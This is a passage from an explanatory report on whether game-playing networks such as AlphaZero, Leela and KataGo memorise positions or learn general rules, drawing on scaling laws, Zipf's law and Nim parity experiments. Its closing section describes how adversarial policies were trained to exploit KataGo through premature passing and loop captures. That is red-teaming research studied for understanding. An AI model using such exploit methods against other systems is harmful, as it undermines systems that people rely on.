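Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start half of its self-play games from such positions, without giving it the answers. After practising on 36 of them, it passed the test on 15 of the other 17 (88.24%). It had learned to evaluate these positions rather than to search them better. In the paper's two examples, the value network at first predicted a win in a drawn position, and after practice it predicted the draw without any search.

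But a random split puts variations of the same position in both groups. Zahavy and colleagues therefore held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, again 17 positions, and trained on the other 36. AlphaZero passed two of the 17 (11.76%), so what it had learned about some blocked positions hardly helped it with others. We would expect this result if it had learned local patterns, which apply only to positions closely related to those it practised. A general heuristic such as "extra pieces are worth little if they can never get out" would have applied to both groups.

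The starting score of 3.64% makes the improvement look larger than it was. It comes from a training run that Zahavy and colleagues shortened to save time, and it covers the whole set rather than the 17 held-out positions. Their fully trained AlphaZero succeeded on 41% of the set with a million simulations and 45% with 100 million, without training on any of the positions. So AlphaZero had already learned something about blocked positions from longer training on ordinary games. This stronger version might have carried its knowledge further, but they did not repeat the experiment with held-out positions on it.

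Zahavy and colleagues chose these positions because engines misjudge them, so a low score on them does not imply that AlphaZero misjudges unfamiliar positions in general.

### Other board sizes and other rules

Some networks can play on a larger board without any new training. A fully convolutional network accepts a board of any size because it applies the same small filters to every part of the board. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train such networks on a wide variety of board games, then tested them on other versions of the same game and on entirely different games (*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*). In several cases the network played the new version very well straight away, especially when it moved from a smaller game to a larger one.

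When the two games differed by more than board size or shape, a network often benefited from its earlier training only after further training on the new game. In some cases the earlier training did harm that further training failed to undo. *AlphaViT*, which describes transformers that can handle several board sizes, summarises the same work by saying that networks struggled when the rules or mechanics differed substantially.

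The tests across board sizes in *AlphaViT* also involved retraining. Its networks trained on small boards and then on large ones, and the earlier training improved their play on the large boards. These results don't show that small-board training is enough by itself for a larger board.

Success on a larger board does not by itself show that a network uses general heuristics, because local patterns would also produce it. Three in a row with both ends open is as strong on a 15 × 15 board as on a 7 × 7 one. A convolutional network also does not have to learn that a pattern works the same way everywhere on the board, because its designers built that into the filters. A change of rules is a harder test, since the same arrangement of pieces can be good in one game and bad in another. A network that has learned to value the arrangement, but not what makes it valuable, will then be worse off than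 an untrained one.

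## Do networks learn positions in order of how often they occur?

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) ranked Connect Four positions by how often they came up in self-play. AlphaZero's value network predicted the results of common positions more accurately than those of rare ones, even though a conventional program solves the rare ones much faster. A network that stored positions one at a time, starting with the most common, would produce this result. But so could a network that learned general rules and fitted them best to the positions it trained on most, so the result is not conclusive evidence of memorisation.

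### Zipf's law in games

Zipf's law describes how quickly frequencies fall when items are ranked from most to least common:

$$S(n) \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

*S(n)* is the frequency of the *n*-th most common item. For words in a language, α is close to 1, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. Earlier researchers had found the same law in the openings of human chess and Go games. Neumann and Gros found it in AlphaZero's self-play games of Connect Four, Checkers, Pentago (players line up five marbles on a board with rotating quarters) and Oware (players sow and capture seeds). The exponents were mostly between 0.8 and 1.0, and were almost identical for networks of different sizes playing the same game.

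The law follows from the way a game branches. Suppose that every turn offers *b* moves, the players choose at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After *t* moves there are *b<sup>t</sup>* possible positions, so each occurs in one game out of *b<sup>t</sup>* on average. Only positions from earlier turns are more common, and there are roughly *b<sup>t</sup>*/(*b* − 1) of them. A position's frequency is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which gives α = 1.

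If each turn offers seven equally likely moves, the 7 positions after the first move take ranks 1 to 7, and each occurs in one game in seven. The 49 positions after the second move take ranks 8 to 56, and each occurs in one game in 49. A graph of frequency against rank therefore looks like a staircase. In a real game, the number of legal moves varies and different sequences can lead to the same position, which smooths the stairs into a line.

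Neumann and Gros got nearly the same line from random games of Connect Four and Pentago. Zipf's law in self-play games is therefore no evidence about what a network has learned, but it affects how much a network could gain by memorising. If ten billion positions followed the law with α = 1, the 100,000 most common would account for about half of all visits. In a game that lasts ten turns, with ten possible moves on each, these are roughly the positions from the first five turns, so memorising them would cover the opening and almost nothing after it.

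### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge, called quanta, in order of how often each is useful. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network has either learned it or not. They developed this theory to explain why language models' errors fall smoothly as the models get larger.

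Suppose that the *k*-th most useful quantum matters in a fraction *p<sub>k</sub>* of training samples, and that these fractions follow Zipf's law with α greater than 1:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-\alpha}}{\zeta(\alpha)}$$

where ζ(α) is the sum of *k*<sup>−α</sup> over all *k*, which makes the fractions add up to 1. Learning a quantum reduces the loss by Δ on every sample that needs it. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta still has the extra loss on samples that need any of the others, so its average loss is

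$$L_n = L_\infty + \Delta \sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; L_\infty + \frac{\Delta}{(\alpha-1)\,\zeta(\alpha)}\; n^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

where *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that remains when the network has learned everything. If each quantum takes up *c* parameters, a network with *N* parameters has room for *n = N/c* of them, and

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto N^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

With α = 1.4, a network ten times larger would have about 60% less avoidable loss. A shortage of training data has a similar effect. If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, the number of quanta it can learn from *D* samples grows as *D*<sup>1/α</sup>.

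Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Larger networks solved more subtasks, roughly in order from the most common to the rarest. Each subtask went abruptly from unsolved to solved at a certain network size, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as network size increased.

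Language models fit the quantization model less well. Their predictions of most words improved gradually across several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because predicting most words depends on several quanta. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

The model does not work for AlphaZero if each position is a quantum. When α is 1 or less, the frequencies of infinitely many quanta have no finite sum, so the formula fails. With a finite list and α = 1, each tenfold increase in network size would remove the same amount of loss, so loss would not follow a power law. Even at α = 1.05, the highest exponent that Neumann and Gros report, a network ten times larger would have only 11% less avoidable loss. If AlphaZero learns quanta at all, they are probably larger than single positions.

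### Common and rare positions in Connect Four

In an earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero networks of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago. They measured playing strength by a number γ, defined so that a player with strength γ<sub>1</sub> beats one with strength γ<sub>2</sub> with probability γ<sub>1</sub>/(γ<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>). With enough training, γ grew as a power of the number of parameters. Elo ratings are proportional to the logarithm of γ, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of Elo points, until the networks came close to perfect play.

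Neumann and Gros compared the networks' value predictions with the true results from a Connect Four solver to see where the larger networks were better. The squared error tended to rise as positions got rarer, and larger networks had lower errors. The solver took exponentially less time as positions got rarer, because rare positions usually come late in the game, when few continuations remain.

We would expect the opposite from look-ahead inside the network, which should be most accurate near the end of the game. But these networks had only three hidden layers, which left little room for look-ahead, so the result may not apply to a 15-layer Leela transformer. The layers were also fully connected, so a network had to learn the same arrangement of discs separately for each part of the board. A convolutional network would not have to do this, so it might depend less on how often each position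 occurred.

Frequency may not be the cause of the errors either. Common positions come early in the game and rare ones late, so any difference between early and late positions will look like an effect of frequency. For example, results may vary less among early positions. The first player wins Connect Four by starting in the middle, so most of the common positions in games between strong players may have the same result. A network could predict that result without telling the positions apart. Later positions can differ by one disc and have opposite results, which makes them harder for a network even when a solver solves them quickly.

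The error curves also leave out positions that came up only once, because Neumann and Gros could not rank them reliably. These were most of the distinct positions in training, and memorisation should help least with them.

In another experiment, Neumann and Gros changed how much randomness the trained agents used when choosing moves. With less randomness, the agents repeated the same games, which changed how often each position occurred. The advantage of larger networks over smaller ones also changed, even in a range where the randomness did not affect how often an agent chose a best move. The advantage therefore seems to depend on which positions the games reach. This fits the idea that larger networks use their extra capacity for particular kinds of position, although the relation between position frequencies and the advantage was not linear, as the quantization model predicts it should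 be.

### Larger networks that play worse

In Oware and Checkers, strength increased with network size up to a point and then fell, a decline researchers call inverse scaling. Networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings than the larger Oware networks, so the larger networks had not reached perfect play.

Neumann and Gros connect the fall to how Checkers and Oware end. Both games start with a full board, and players remove pieces until few are left, so many games pass through the same late positions. Two kings can be arranged on a Checkers board in only 992 ways, and three seeds on an Oware board in 1,728. In Oware, the 100 most common positions all come from the opening, but from about rank 164 onwards, more than 80% come from the end of the game. Connect Four and Pentago don't have these common late positions, because players keep adding pieces until the game is over.

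The value error of all but the largest Oware networks jumps, in some cases tenfold, at the frequency rank where late positions begin to dominate. Larger networks predict late positions better and early positions worse. This trade-off is bad for playing strength because a search can easily work out a position with three seeds left, but relies on the network in the opening.

During training, the largest Oware network's error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest this is because the correct prediction for an opening position changes as the players improve, whereas a nearly finished game has the same result whoever is playing. Other research has found that changing targets can leave some of a network's units permanently inactive. A large network might therefore keep predicting endings well, because their targets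 stay fixed, but fail to relearn the openings. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and removing late positions from training did not by itself solve the problem.

The quantization model does not predict such forgetting, because in that model a larger network learns everything a smaller one does and more. The result suggests that the Oware networks used largely separate knowledge for openings and endings. If one general heuristic had covered both, we would expect predictions of both to improve together. But the separate knowledge could be memorised positions, local patterns, or one general heuristic for each stage of the game.

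### Network size and training data in chess

The chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues are much larger, and they learned from ChessBench, a fixed dataset in which Stockfish evaluated 15.3 billion moves from ten million human games. In 2024, strength rose steadily with size across three networks. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess transformer that can follow instructions about playing style, rated the same three networks against a weakened Stockfish and ranked them in a different order of strength.

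| Parameters | Elo, Ruoss and colleagues | Puzzles solved | Elo, *CHSM8* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% | 2403 |
| 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% | 2584 |
| 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% | 2505 |

In the 2024 ratings, making the network 15 times larger added 234 points, and then doubling its size added 40, only slightly more than the margin of error. The order of the two largest networks in *CHSM8* is weak evidence, because their Stockfish opponent was rated 2000. Both networks would score about 95% or more against it, so a few draws could decide which ranked higher.

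More training data also improved accuracy. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted, meaning they matched the training positions at the expense of new ones. They did not overfit with 100,000 games, and accuracy rose further with a million. Few of the test positions had occurred in training, so the gains came mostly from positions the networks could not have memorised.

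The number of layers also affects what a network can learn, even when the number of parameters stays the same. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of equal parameter count but different depths. With two layers, a network solved 54.7% of puzzles, and with four it solved 40.5%, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved about 80%. If parameters simply stored positions, their arrangement would matter much less. Deeper networks can combine information in more steps, which could help with both local patterns and look-ahead.

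Goldberg (2024) accepts that these networks play well in new positions but describes what they do as pattern matching that generalises. He also points out that Stockfish's evaluations gave them far more information than the games alone would have. A person who studied one game a minute for 16 hours a day would need 28.5 years to get through ten million games, yet some players become grandmasters at 13. The networks need far more examples than people do, which is a reason to suspect that they learn many local patterns where a person learns fewer, broader ideas. But the comparison is rough, because people start with knowledge that a network lacks, such as what it means to threaten something.

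### Uniform and natural frequencies

Ruoss and colleagues directly changed how often positions appeared in training. They normally removed duplicates, so the starting position counted no more than a position that occurred in only one game. For comparison, they trained a 9-million-parameter network on the same positions at their natural frequencies, so common openings appeared many times.

| Training | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move |
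|---|---|---|
| Each position equally often | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| Natural frequencies | 49.9% | 48.2% |

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the first network did better because it trained on more varied positions. Its advantage fits learning by frequency, since extra practice on openings helps little with puzzles from the middle of a game, but the size of the advantage is surprising. Their 1,000 test games contain about 63 distinct positions each, and the million training games about 55 each, so repeats probably make up no more than about a fifth of the natural distribution. The second network, trained on that distribution, should therefore still have spent most of its training on varied positions. By comparison, training a network of the same size on about eight times as many samples, from ten times as many games, raised its puzzle score by only about six points. Something else may have gone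 wrong in the run with natural frequencies, and the experiment needs repeating.

The networks trained without duplicates provide better evidence against memorisation. The three main networks went through their data 2.67 times, so even the starting position appeared only a handful of times. Ruoss and colleagues argue that this makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the networks' strong opening play. The networks could still have learned a great deal about openings from the many slightly different positions that games reach in the first ten moves. Removing duplicates makes individual positions equally common, but some patterns still occur in more positions than others.

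### Later networks without search

Networks have since become stronger without becoming larger. The raw policy of Monroe and colleagues' recent Leela transformer is rated 75 points above the largest ChessBench network. It needs about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the ChessBench network, which evaluates every legal move separately. Part of the improvement comes from a component that adapts the connections between squares to the way pieces move. Among small networks of similar size, this component added 83 Elo points to a standard design. A better-designed network can therefore play better with the same number of parameters, as we would expect if it learned rules that apply to many squares at once.

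Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, took the Leela network described in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* and trained it further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. They prefer to call such networks master strength because nobody has tested them against people in games with long thinking times.

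A second version that trained only on puzzles improved the most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points in games. Miłosz and colleagues conclude that a better puzzle solver is not necessarily a stronger player. As in Oware, concentrating on one kind of position made the network worse at others. Puzzles reward sacrifices that would usually be mistakes, so the network may have learned to play such moves too often. A broad habit could explain this change as well as local patterns could.

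### Does learning by frequency imply memorisation?

If a network memorised positions from the most common downwards until it ran out of capacity, its error would be low for common positions and then jump at a certain rank. In a larger network, the jump would come at a less common position. Neumann and Gros found that errors in Connect Four rise smoothly instead. They think this is because positions are not independent, so what a network learns about one often helps with another. If they are right, memorisation as defined in this report cannot be the whole explanation, though a network that memorises each position only approximately could also produce a smooth curve.

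A position's frequency is also a poor guide to how common its features are. In Oware and Checkers, Neumann and Gros counted positions by the difference between the players' captures and found that small differences were far more common than large ones. Leaving out positions that occurred only once changed these counts considerably. A network may therefore get a lot of practice with one-seed leads from positions it sees only once. In the rare chess endings where Leela makes more errors, the patterns may be unfamiliar as well as the exact positions.

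Networks can also learn completely general rules in order of frequency. In the artificial task of Michaud and colleagues, each subtask has a one-line rule that covers 2<sup>100</sup> strings of bits, far too many to memorise, and the networks still learned the common subtasks first. Even a single rule fits best where data are plentiful. If we fit a straight line to *m* noisy measurements, the variance of its estimate at a point *x* is

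$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise and *x̄* is the average of the measured points *x<sub>i</sub>*. Two numbers describe the whole line, and it memorises none of the measurements, but its error is smallest in the middle of the data and grows towards the edges.

To separate memorisation from general learning, researchers would have to change how often a position occurs without changing anything else about it. Connect Four suits this test because a solver can supply the true result of every position. Researchers could collect rare positions with the same number of discs and similar solving times, choose half at random, and add each chosen position to the training data a hundred times. They would then test the network on the repeated positions, on variants with one unimportant disc moved, and on the unrepeated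 half. If the network memorises, it should improve only on the repeated positions. If it learns local patterns, it should also improve on the variants, but by less as more discs change. A similar improvement on all three groups would point to a general heuristic.

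## Can self-play find a short rule when one exists?

Nim has a known short rule for perfect play, so researchers can check whether a system that learns from its own games finds it. Bei Zhou and Søren Riis ran this test in *Impartial Games* (*Machine Learning*, 2026). Their AlphaZero-style system learned good opening moves on two smaller boards, but on one with seven heaps and only 49 counters, its network chose moves hardly better than random ones.

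### The nim-sum

In Nim, players take counters from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last one wins. The nim-sum turns Shannon's rule for the game into a single number. With the heap sizes written in binary, one under another, it has a 1 for each column that contains an odd number of ones and a 0 for each of the others:

$$s = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_n$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the size of heap *i*, and ⊕ means adding in binary without carrying. If *s* is 0, the player to move loses against best play. Otherwise, *x* ⊕ *s* is smaller than *x* for at least one heap size *x*, and reducing that heap to *x* ⊕ *s* is a winning move.

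Zhou and Riis's smallest board starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9. Since 9 ⊕ 9 = 0, the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine. No other move wins, because no other heap has a one in the eights column.

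With heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, each of the three binary columns has exactly two ones, so the nim-sum is 0. Any move changes a single heap and leaves at least one column with an odd number of ones, and the opponent can then return the nim-sum to 0. If the first player takes the heap of three, for example, the opponent reduces the heap of two to one, leaving 1, 1, 4 and 4. The empty board also has a nim-sum of 0, so the player who keeps returning the nim-sum to 0 takes the last counter.

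### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis combined MCTS with a policy network and a value network that shared one LSTM layer. An LSTM reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The input represented each counter as a 1, with a −1 between heaps, so the network had to count the counters in each heap itself.

The last column of the table gives the share of positions that are wins for the player to move. This share follows from the rule and is not from the paper.

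| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Policy network's first choice | Value network correct | Positions that are wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | Well above random | 90% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Smaller advantage | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About random | About 50% | 93.6% |

The value network's 90% accuracy on five heaps does not show that it had learned the rule. Zhou and Riis treat 50% as chance, but a program that called every position a win would be right at least 90% of the time on all three boards. The 50% on seven heaps probably does mean that the network had learned nothing. The players alternate, so about half of the positions in each self-play game belong to the eventual loser, and a network that cannot tell the two halves apart will predict values near zero. The seven-heap network did this for every move it considered from the starting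 position.

Playing strength also improved more slowly with more heaps. Zhou and Riis rated each version of the system by matches against its predecessors. The Elo rating rose quickly from the start with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training.

Individual positions show how narrow the five-heap network's knowledge was. From the starting position, it gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. A search of 65,536 simulations tried the winning move once, and a search of 4.2 million tried it about nine times. The search settings may have contributed to this failure. Zhou and Riis used a factor *C* that starts at about 0.25, after constant values from 1 to 3 had performed poorly, and a low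 *C* makes the search less likely to try moves to which the policy network gives a low probability.

Search corrected the network in a six-heap position with only one winning move. The four moves the network rated highest all lose, but the search put 53.7% of its visits on the winning move after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after 4.2 million. Search did not help at the start of the seven-heap game, where three moves win. Zhou and Riis list one of these incorrectly, as taking seven counters from the heap of nine instead of three. The other two together received under 2% of 4.2 million visits, less than the roughly 4% they would have received from an even split among the 49 legal moves.

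The five-heap system had far more opportunity to memorise positions than the seven-heap one. Suppose each round of training used 100 games, as the paper seems to mean, and games lasted as long as random ones. Training would then have visited each position about 130 times on average in 500 rounds on five heaps, but about once in 420 rounds on seven. Zhou and Riis conclude that the system memorised common positions and could not generalise to others. But AlphaZero learned to play chess middlegames well with about as little repetition as the seven-heap system had, so a lack of repetition cannot fully explain the weaker result on seven heaps.

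### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion can have large gaps in its knowledge if it can steer the game away from them. Allis's Connect Four program was a champion when it moved first.

The gap between a champion and an expert can be large. Suppose a Nim board has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, every move removes a whole heap, so neither player has a meaningful choice and the first player takes the last counter. A player can therefore be a champion by memorising one move. An expert also has to play positions in which the heap of two remains and some of the others have gone. In those positions,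 the right move is to take two counters from the heap of two if the number of single counters is even, and one if it is odd.

Elo ratings from self-play are only weak evidence of champion-level play, because a system's earlier versions may share its weaknesses and so fail to exploit its mistakes. Superhuman Go programs that lose to specially trained opponents are a well-known example of strong players that are not experts.

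### Why parity is hard to learn by association

Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column, meaning whether the column has an odd or even number of 1s. A partial view of the board can reveal nothing about parity. Suppose there are three heaps, each with zero to seven counters, and one is hidden. Whatever the other two contain, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the hidden heap makes the position a loss for the player to move. If all eight sizes are equally likely, that player is in a winning position with probability 7/8, and seeing the other two heaps does not change this probability.

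A partly hidden chess board tells you much more about who is winning. If White has an extra queen on the visible half, White is probably winning. In Go, the stones in one corner show who is ahead there, which helps predict who will win the game.

To put this more generally, let *x* be a string of random bits and *S* a set of places in it. Define

$$\chi_S(x) = (-1)^{\sum_{i\in S} x_i}$$

which is +1 if the bits in *S* contain an even number of ones and −1 if they contain an odd number. For any two different sets *S* and *T*, the average of χ<sub>*S*</sub>(*x*) χ<sub>*T*</sub>(*x*) is exactly zero. A network that has worked out the parity of 19 bits out of 20 therefore predicts the parity of all 20 no better than a coin toss. Networks learn by small adjustments that each improve their predictions slightly, but here a nearly complete answer earns no improvement over no answer. The difficulty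 grows with the number of bits, and the networks of Michaud and colleagues learned the parity of three bits without trouble.

Self-play makes this worse because its early results come from poor players. In chess, even a beginner wins more often with an extra queen, so the first random games already contain a useful signal, and a slightly better network then produces slightly better games. In Nim, one later mistake may lose the game from a won position, which is then wrongly labelled as lost. Zhou and Riis found in 2023 that when a modest share of labels were wrong, networks could do no better than guess the parity of moderately long strings.

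Their Nim boards are slightly more informative than this argument implies, because the heaps have different maximum sizes. On the five-heap board, only the largest heap can contain eight or more counters. Whenever it does, the player to move can force a win, so a fifth of all positions can be judged from that heap alone. A network could learn this pattern by association and gain some accuracy without learning the rule.

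### Is the trouble parity or self-play?

Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find out whether the network or the training method caused the failure. In one, they replaced the networks with tables that had a separate entry for each position, and kept everything else the same. On five heaps, the tables reached about 80% accuracy on both moves and results, which for moves was about twice the policy network's accuracy. So self-play had produced good enough training targets on this board, and a system that could only memorise made better use of them than a network that could in principle generalise. But they did not try the tables on larger boards, where most positions would come up too rarely to fill the tables reliably, so it is unclear how much of the failure on seven heaps comes from self-play.

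The other experiment changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, the other only from those of 3 and 7, and a player with no counters left lost. The best plan is to take one counter per turn, which makes a player's supply last as long as possible. The policy network learned this within ten rounds of training. This shows that the software worked and the input format was usable, but it is weak evidence about whether the network can learn parity, because taking one counter is a good move in every position. A fairer comparison would use a game in which the best move depends on the whole board but part of the board still gives some information about it.

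The network was an LSTM, which can in principle compute the nim-sum by counting each heap in turn and combining the count with a running nim-sum. Garrido Merchán also tested a network whose parameters a language model had written directly. On three heaps of up to seven counters, it never loses from any of the 448 winning positions. A network can therefore contain the rule, at least on a small board, and the difficulty is in learning it through training.

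Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every architecture or setting. Their LSTM is sensitive to the order of the heaps, which doesn't matter in the game, and a network that ignored the order might learn faster. Their largest experiments were also far smaller than DeepMind's. The results show that one reasonable version of the method fails on a simple game, but a better design or much more training might succeed.

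### Showing the network the previous position

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, tried to make the problem easier, mainly by giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. The best move in Nim depends only on the current position, but knowing the previous one can make that move much easier to compute.

Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of 0. The opponent reduces the 5 to 4. Since 5 ⊕ 4 = 1, the nim-sum is now 1, and the player can work this out from the changed heap alone, even if there are a hundred heaps. The player then looks for a heap that gets smaller when combined with 1. The 4 would become 5 and the 6 would become 7, but the 3 would become 2, so the player reduces the 3 to 2 to make the nim-sum 0 again.

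Riis trained networks on this task with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using generated examples instead of self-play. He generated a million examples, each with a balanced position, a random move away from it and the full set of correct replies, and used 80% of them for training. The networks had two hidden layers and received the heap sizes in binary. Given only the current position, a network found a correct reply in about 8% of test cases. By a rough count of legal and winning moves, a random legal move would succeed in 7%. When the network also received the preceding balanced position, accuracy rose to 99.998%.

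This board has about 10<sup>24</sup> positions, so the network cannot have succeeded by memorising them. It had learned something close to a general rule, though Riis did not test it on other board sizes. It also learned the rule in stages. After 23 passes through the data, it was right 54% of the time, and nearly all of its wrong answers were off only in the last binary digit, which it learned to get right later.

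The noise of self-play cannot have caused the failure with a single position, because all the labels were correct. This supports Zhou and Riis's view that parity itself is a large part of the problem, but the evidence comes from one training run on one type of small network.

The extra position also provides much of the answer, because in every training example the earlier position had a nim-sum of 0. A player can rely on that only after making a correct move. The local rule can restore a nim-sum of 0 after the opponent changes it, but it requires an earlier position with that sum, so it does not help with the first move from heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Riis does not claim that self-play would discover the rule.

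He also tried using complete simulated games. If both players always take one counter, the length of the game equals the total number of counters, so the winner shows whether the total is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Games between simple players that take two, four or eight counters whenever possible give the other digits. A network that had learned to imitate all four players correctly classified 2,000 test positions as won or lost, compared with 76.8% for the first player alone. Two of the four imitations gave the right result in only about 74% of games, so the network could not have recovered the whole nim-sum reliably.

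Riis also proves that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size when given only a single position as input. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks with unrestricted weights, including the ones he trained. It also does not cover an LSTM whose number of steps grows with the board, so it cannot explain the self-play results.

### Parity in chess positions

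Zhou and Riis argue that Leela has a milder form of the same weakness. They tested a strong network from the T60 series, which Haque and colleagues also used for endgames, and give three examples of its mistakes.

Only one of the examples clearly involves parity. Zhou and Riis constructed a position in which the pawns on one side of the board work like a variant of Nim with heaps of three and two. White wins by pushing the c-pawn, but the policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7% and a losing push of the a-pawn 50.4%. The value network evaluated both moves correctly, giving White a 90.3% chance of winning after the c-pawn push and 18.4% after the a-pawn push, and the search found the winning move within three nodes. A network that could not handle this kind of parity at all should have got the values wrong too.

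The second example is a checkmate in two moves that begins with a queen sacrifice. The policy network preferred a knight move, and the search needed 15 nodes to find the mate. In the third, from a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after searching more than a million nodes. That is a serious failure, but Zhou and Riis do not show that either position depends on parity, and Leela may have just overlooked an unusual move.

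Their broader claim, that Leela handles zugzwang poorly, also covers manoeuvres that deliberately lose a move. Both resemble Nim, because the result can depend on whether a player has an odd or even number of spare moves. But three chosen positions cannot show how common the errors are. In Haque and colleagues' endings of pawn against pawn, the strong raw policy erred in only 0.44% of positions. Chess usually involves a handful of spare moves, and a network can learn the parity of a few bits as a set of local patterns. The general rule becomes necessary only when the number of bits is large.

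### From Nim to chess and Go

The nim-sum fits in one line of code, but self-play failed to find it on a board with 49 counters. A network can fail to learn a strategy even when its description is short, so description length alone cannot predict what a network stores. It also matters whether part of the strategy is useful without the rest. In chess, piece values alone predict many results, and each further pattern improves the prediction a little. Chess could therefore be easier to learn than Nim, even if the shortest description of its strategy is much longer.

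Even if researchers found only a large stock of local patterns in the chess network Leela, chess could still have a short rule. Training might miss a rule like Nim's because nothing would reward the network for finding half of it. A failure on Nim also does not show that chess networks rely on memorised positions, because chess has patterns they can learn and use in new positions.

Zhou and Riis expect the difficulty to extend to all impartial games, in which both players have the same moves. They base this on the Sprague-Grundy theorem, which states that every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap. But Riis is more cautious. He points out that some impartial games never require a player to combine many heaps, and that in others even finding the equivalent heap is hard, for a different reason.

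Chess and Go are not impartial games, although parts of them can behave like one. In *Higher Nimbers in pawn endgames on large chessboards*, Elkies constructed pawn endings that contain the equivalent of large Nim heaps, but only on boards larger than the standard one. Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the Nim results, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, states that the results do not diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

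The Go positions most like Nim are probably late endgames of the kind in which KataGo missed winning moves. In these, a player has to combine the values of separate regions exactly. Unlike a single Nim heap, a single region gives useful information, because the move that gains the most there is often the best on the board.

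## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents in some positions?

When KataGo misses a better endgame move, the move it plays is often only slightly worse. But it can also lose a large group of stones, and with it the game, to an opponent that plays at a beginner's level. This happens mainly when the group forms a closed loop.

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group, removing it from the board, by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at the same time to capture it. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, and players often don't bother to capture it. It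 can still survive if its owner first captures some of the stones around it, so when two groups without eyes surround each other, the one that runs out of liberties first is captured.

### An opponent trained against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program, which they call an adversary, started from random parameters, with a network much smaller than KataGo's. It played only against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Unlike ordinary MCTS, its search used KataGo's policy network to choose moves on KataGo's turns, so it explored what KataGo was likely to play instead of what a good opponent would play.

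An adversary that plays randomly would almost never beat KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against weak networks from early in KataGo's training. As its win rate rose, they matched it against stronger networks, then let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the scoring rules used, dead stones count until someone captures them, so a player can lose a large territory if a few stray stones remain in it. After its last move, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, even though it was one move from losing by 86. This trick failed once KataGo searched 32 positions per move, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely.

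Wang and colleagues added that rule to KataGo and trained a second adversary, which found the weakness with loops. In one game they analyse, the adversary plays White so badly that KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White starts a small group that would normally be dead. Black surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. From move 74, White slowly surrounds the ring. Black could save the ring until move 189, and a person who had played for only a few months might have found the move, but KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the ring. In such games, its value network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture.

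The table shows how often the second adversary beat KataGo without the added passing rule. A visit is one simulation of the search.

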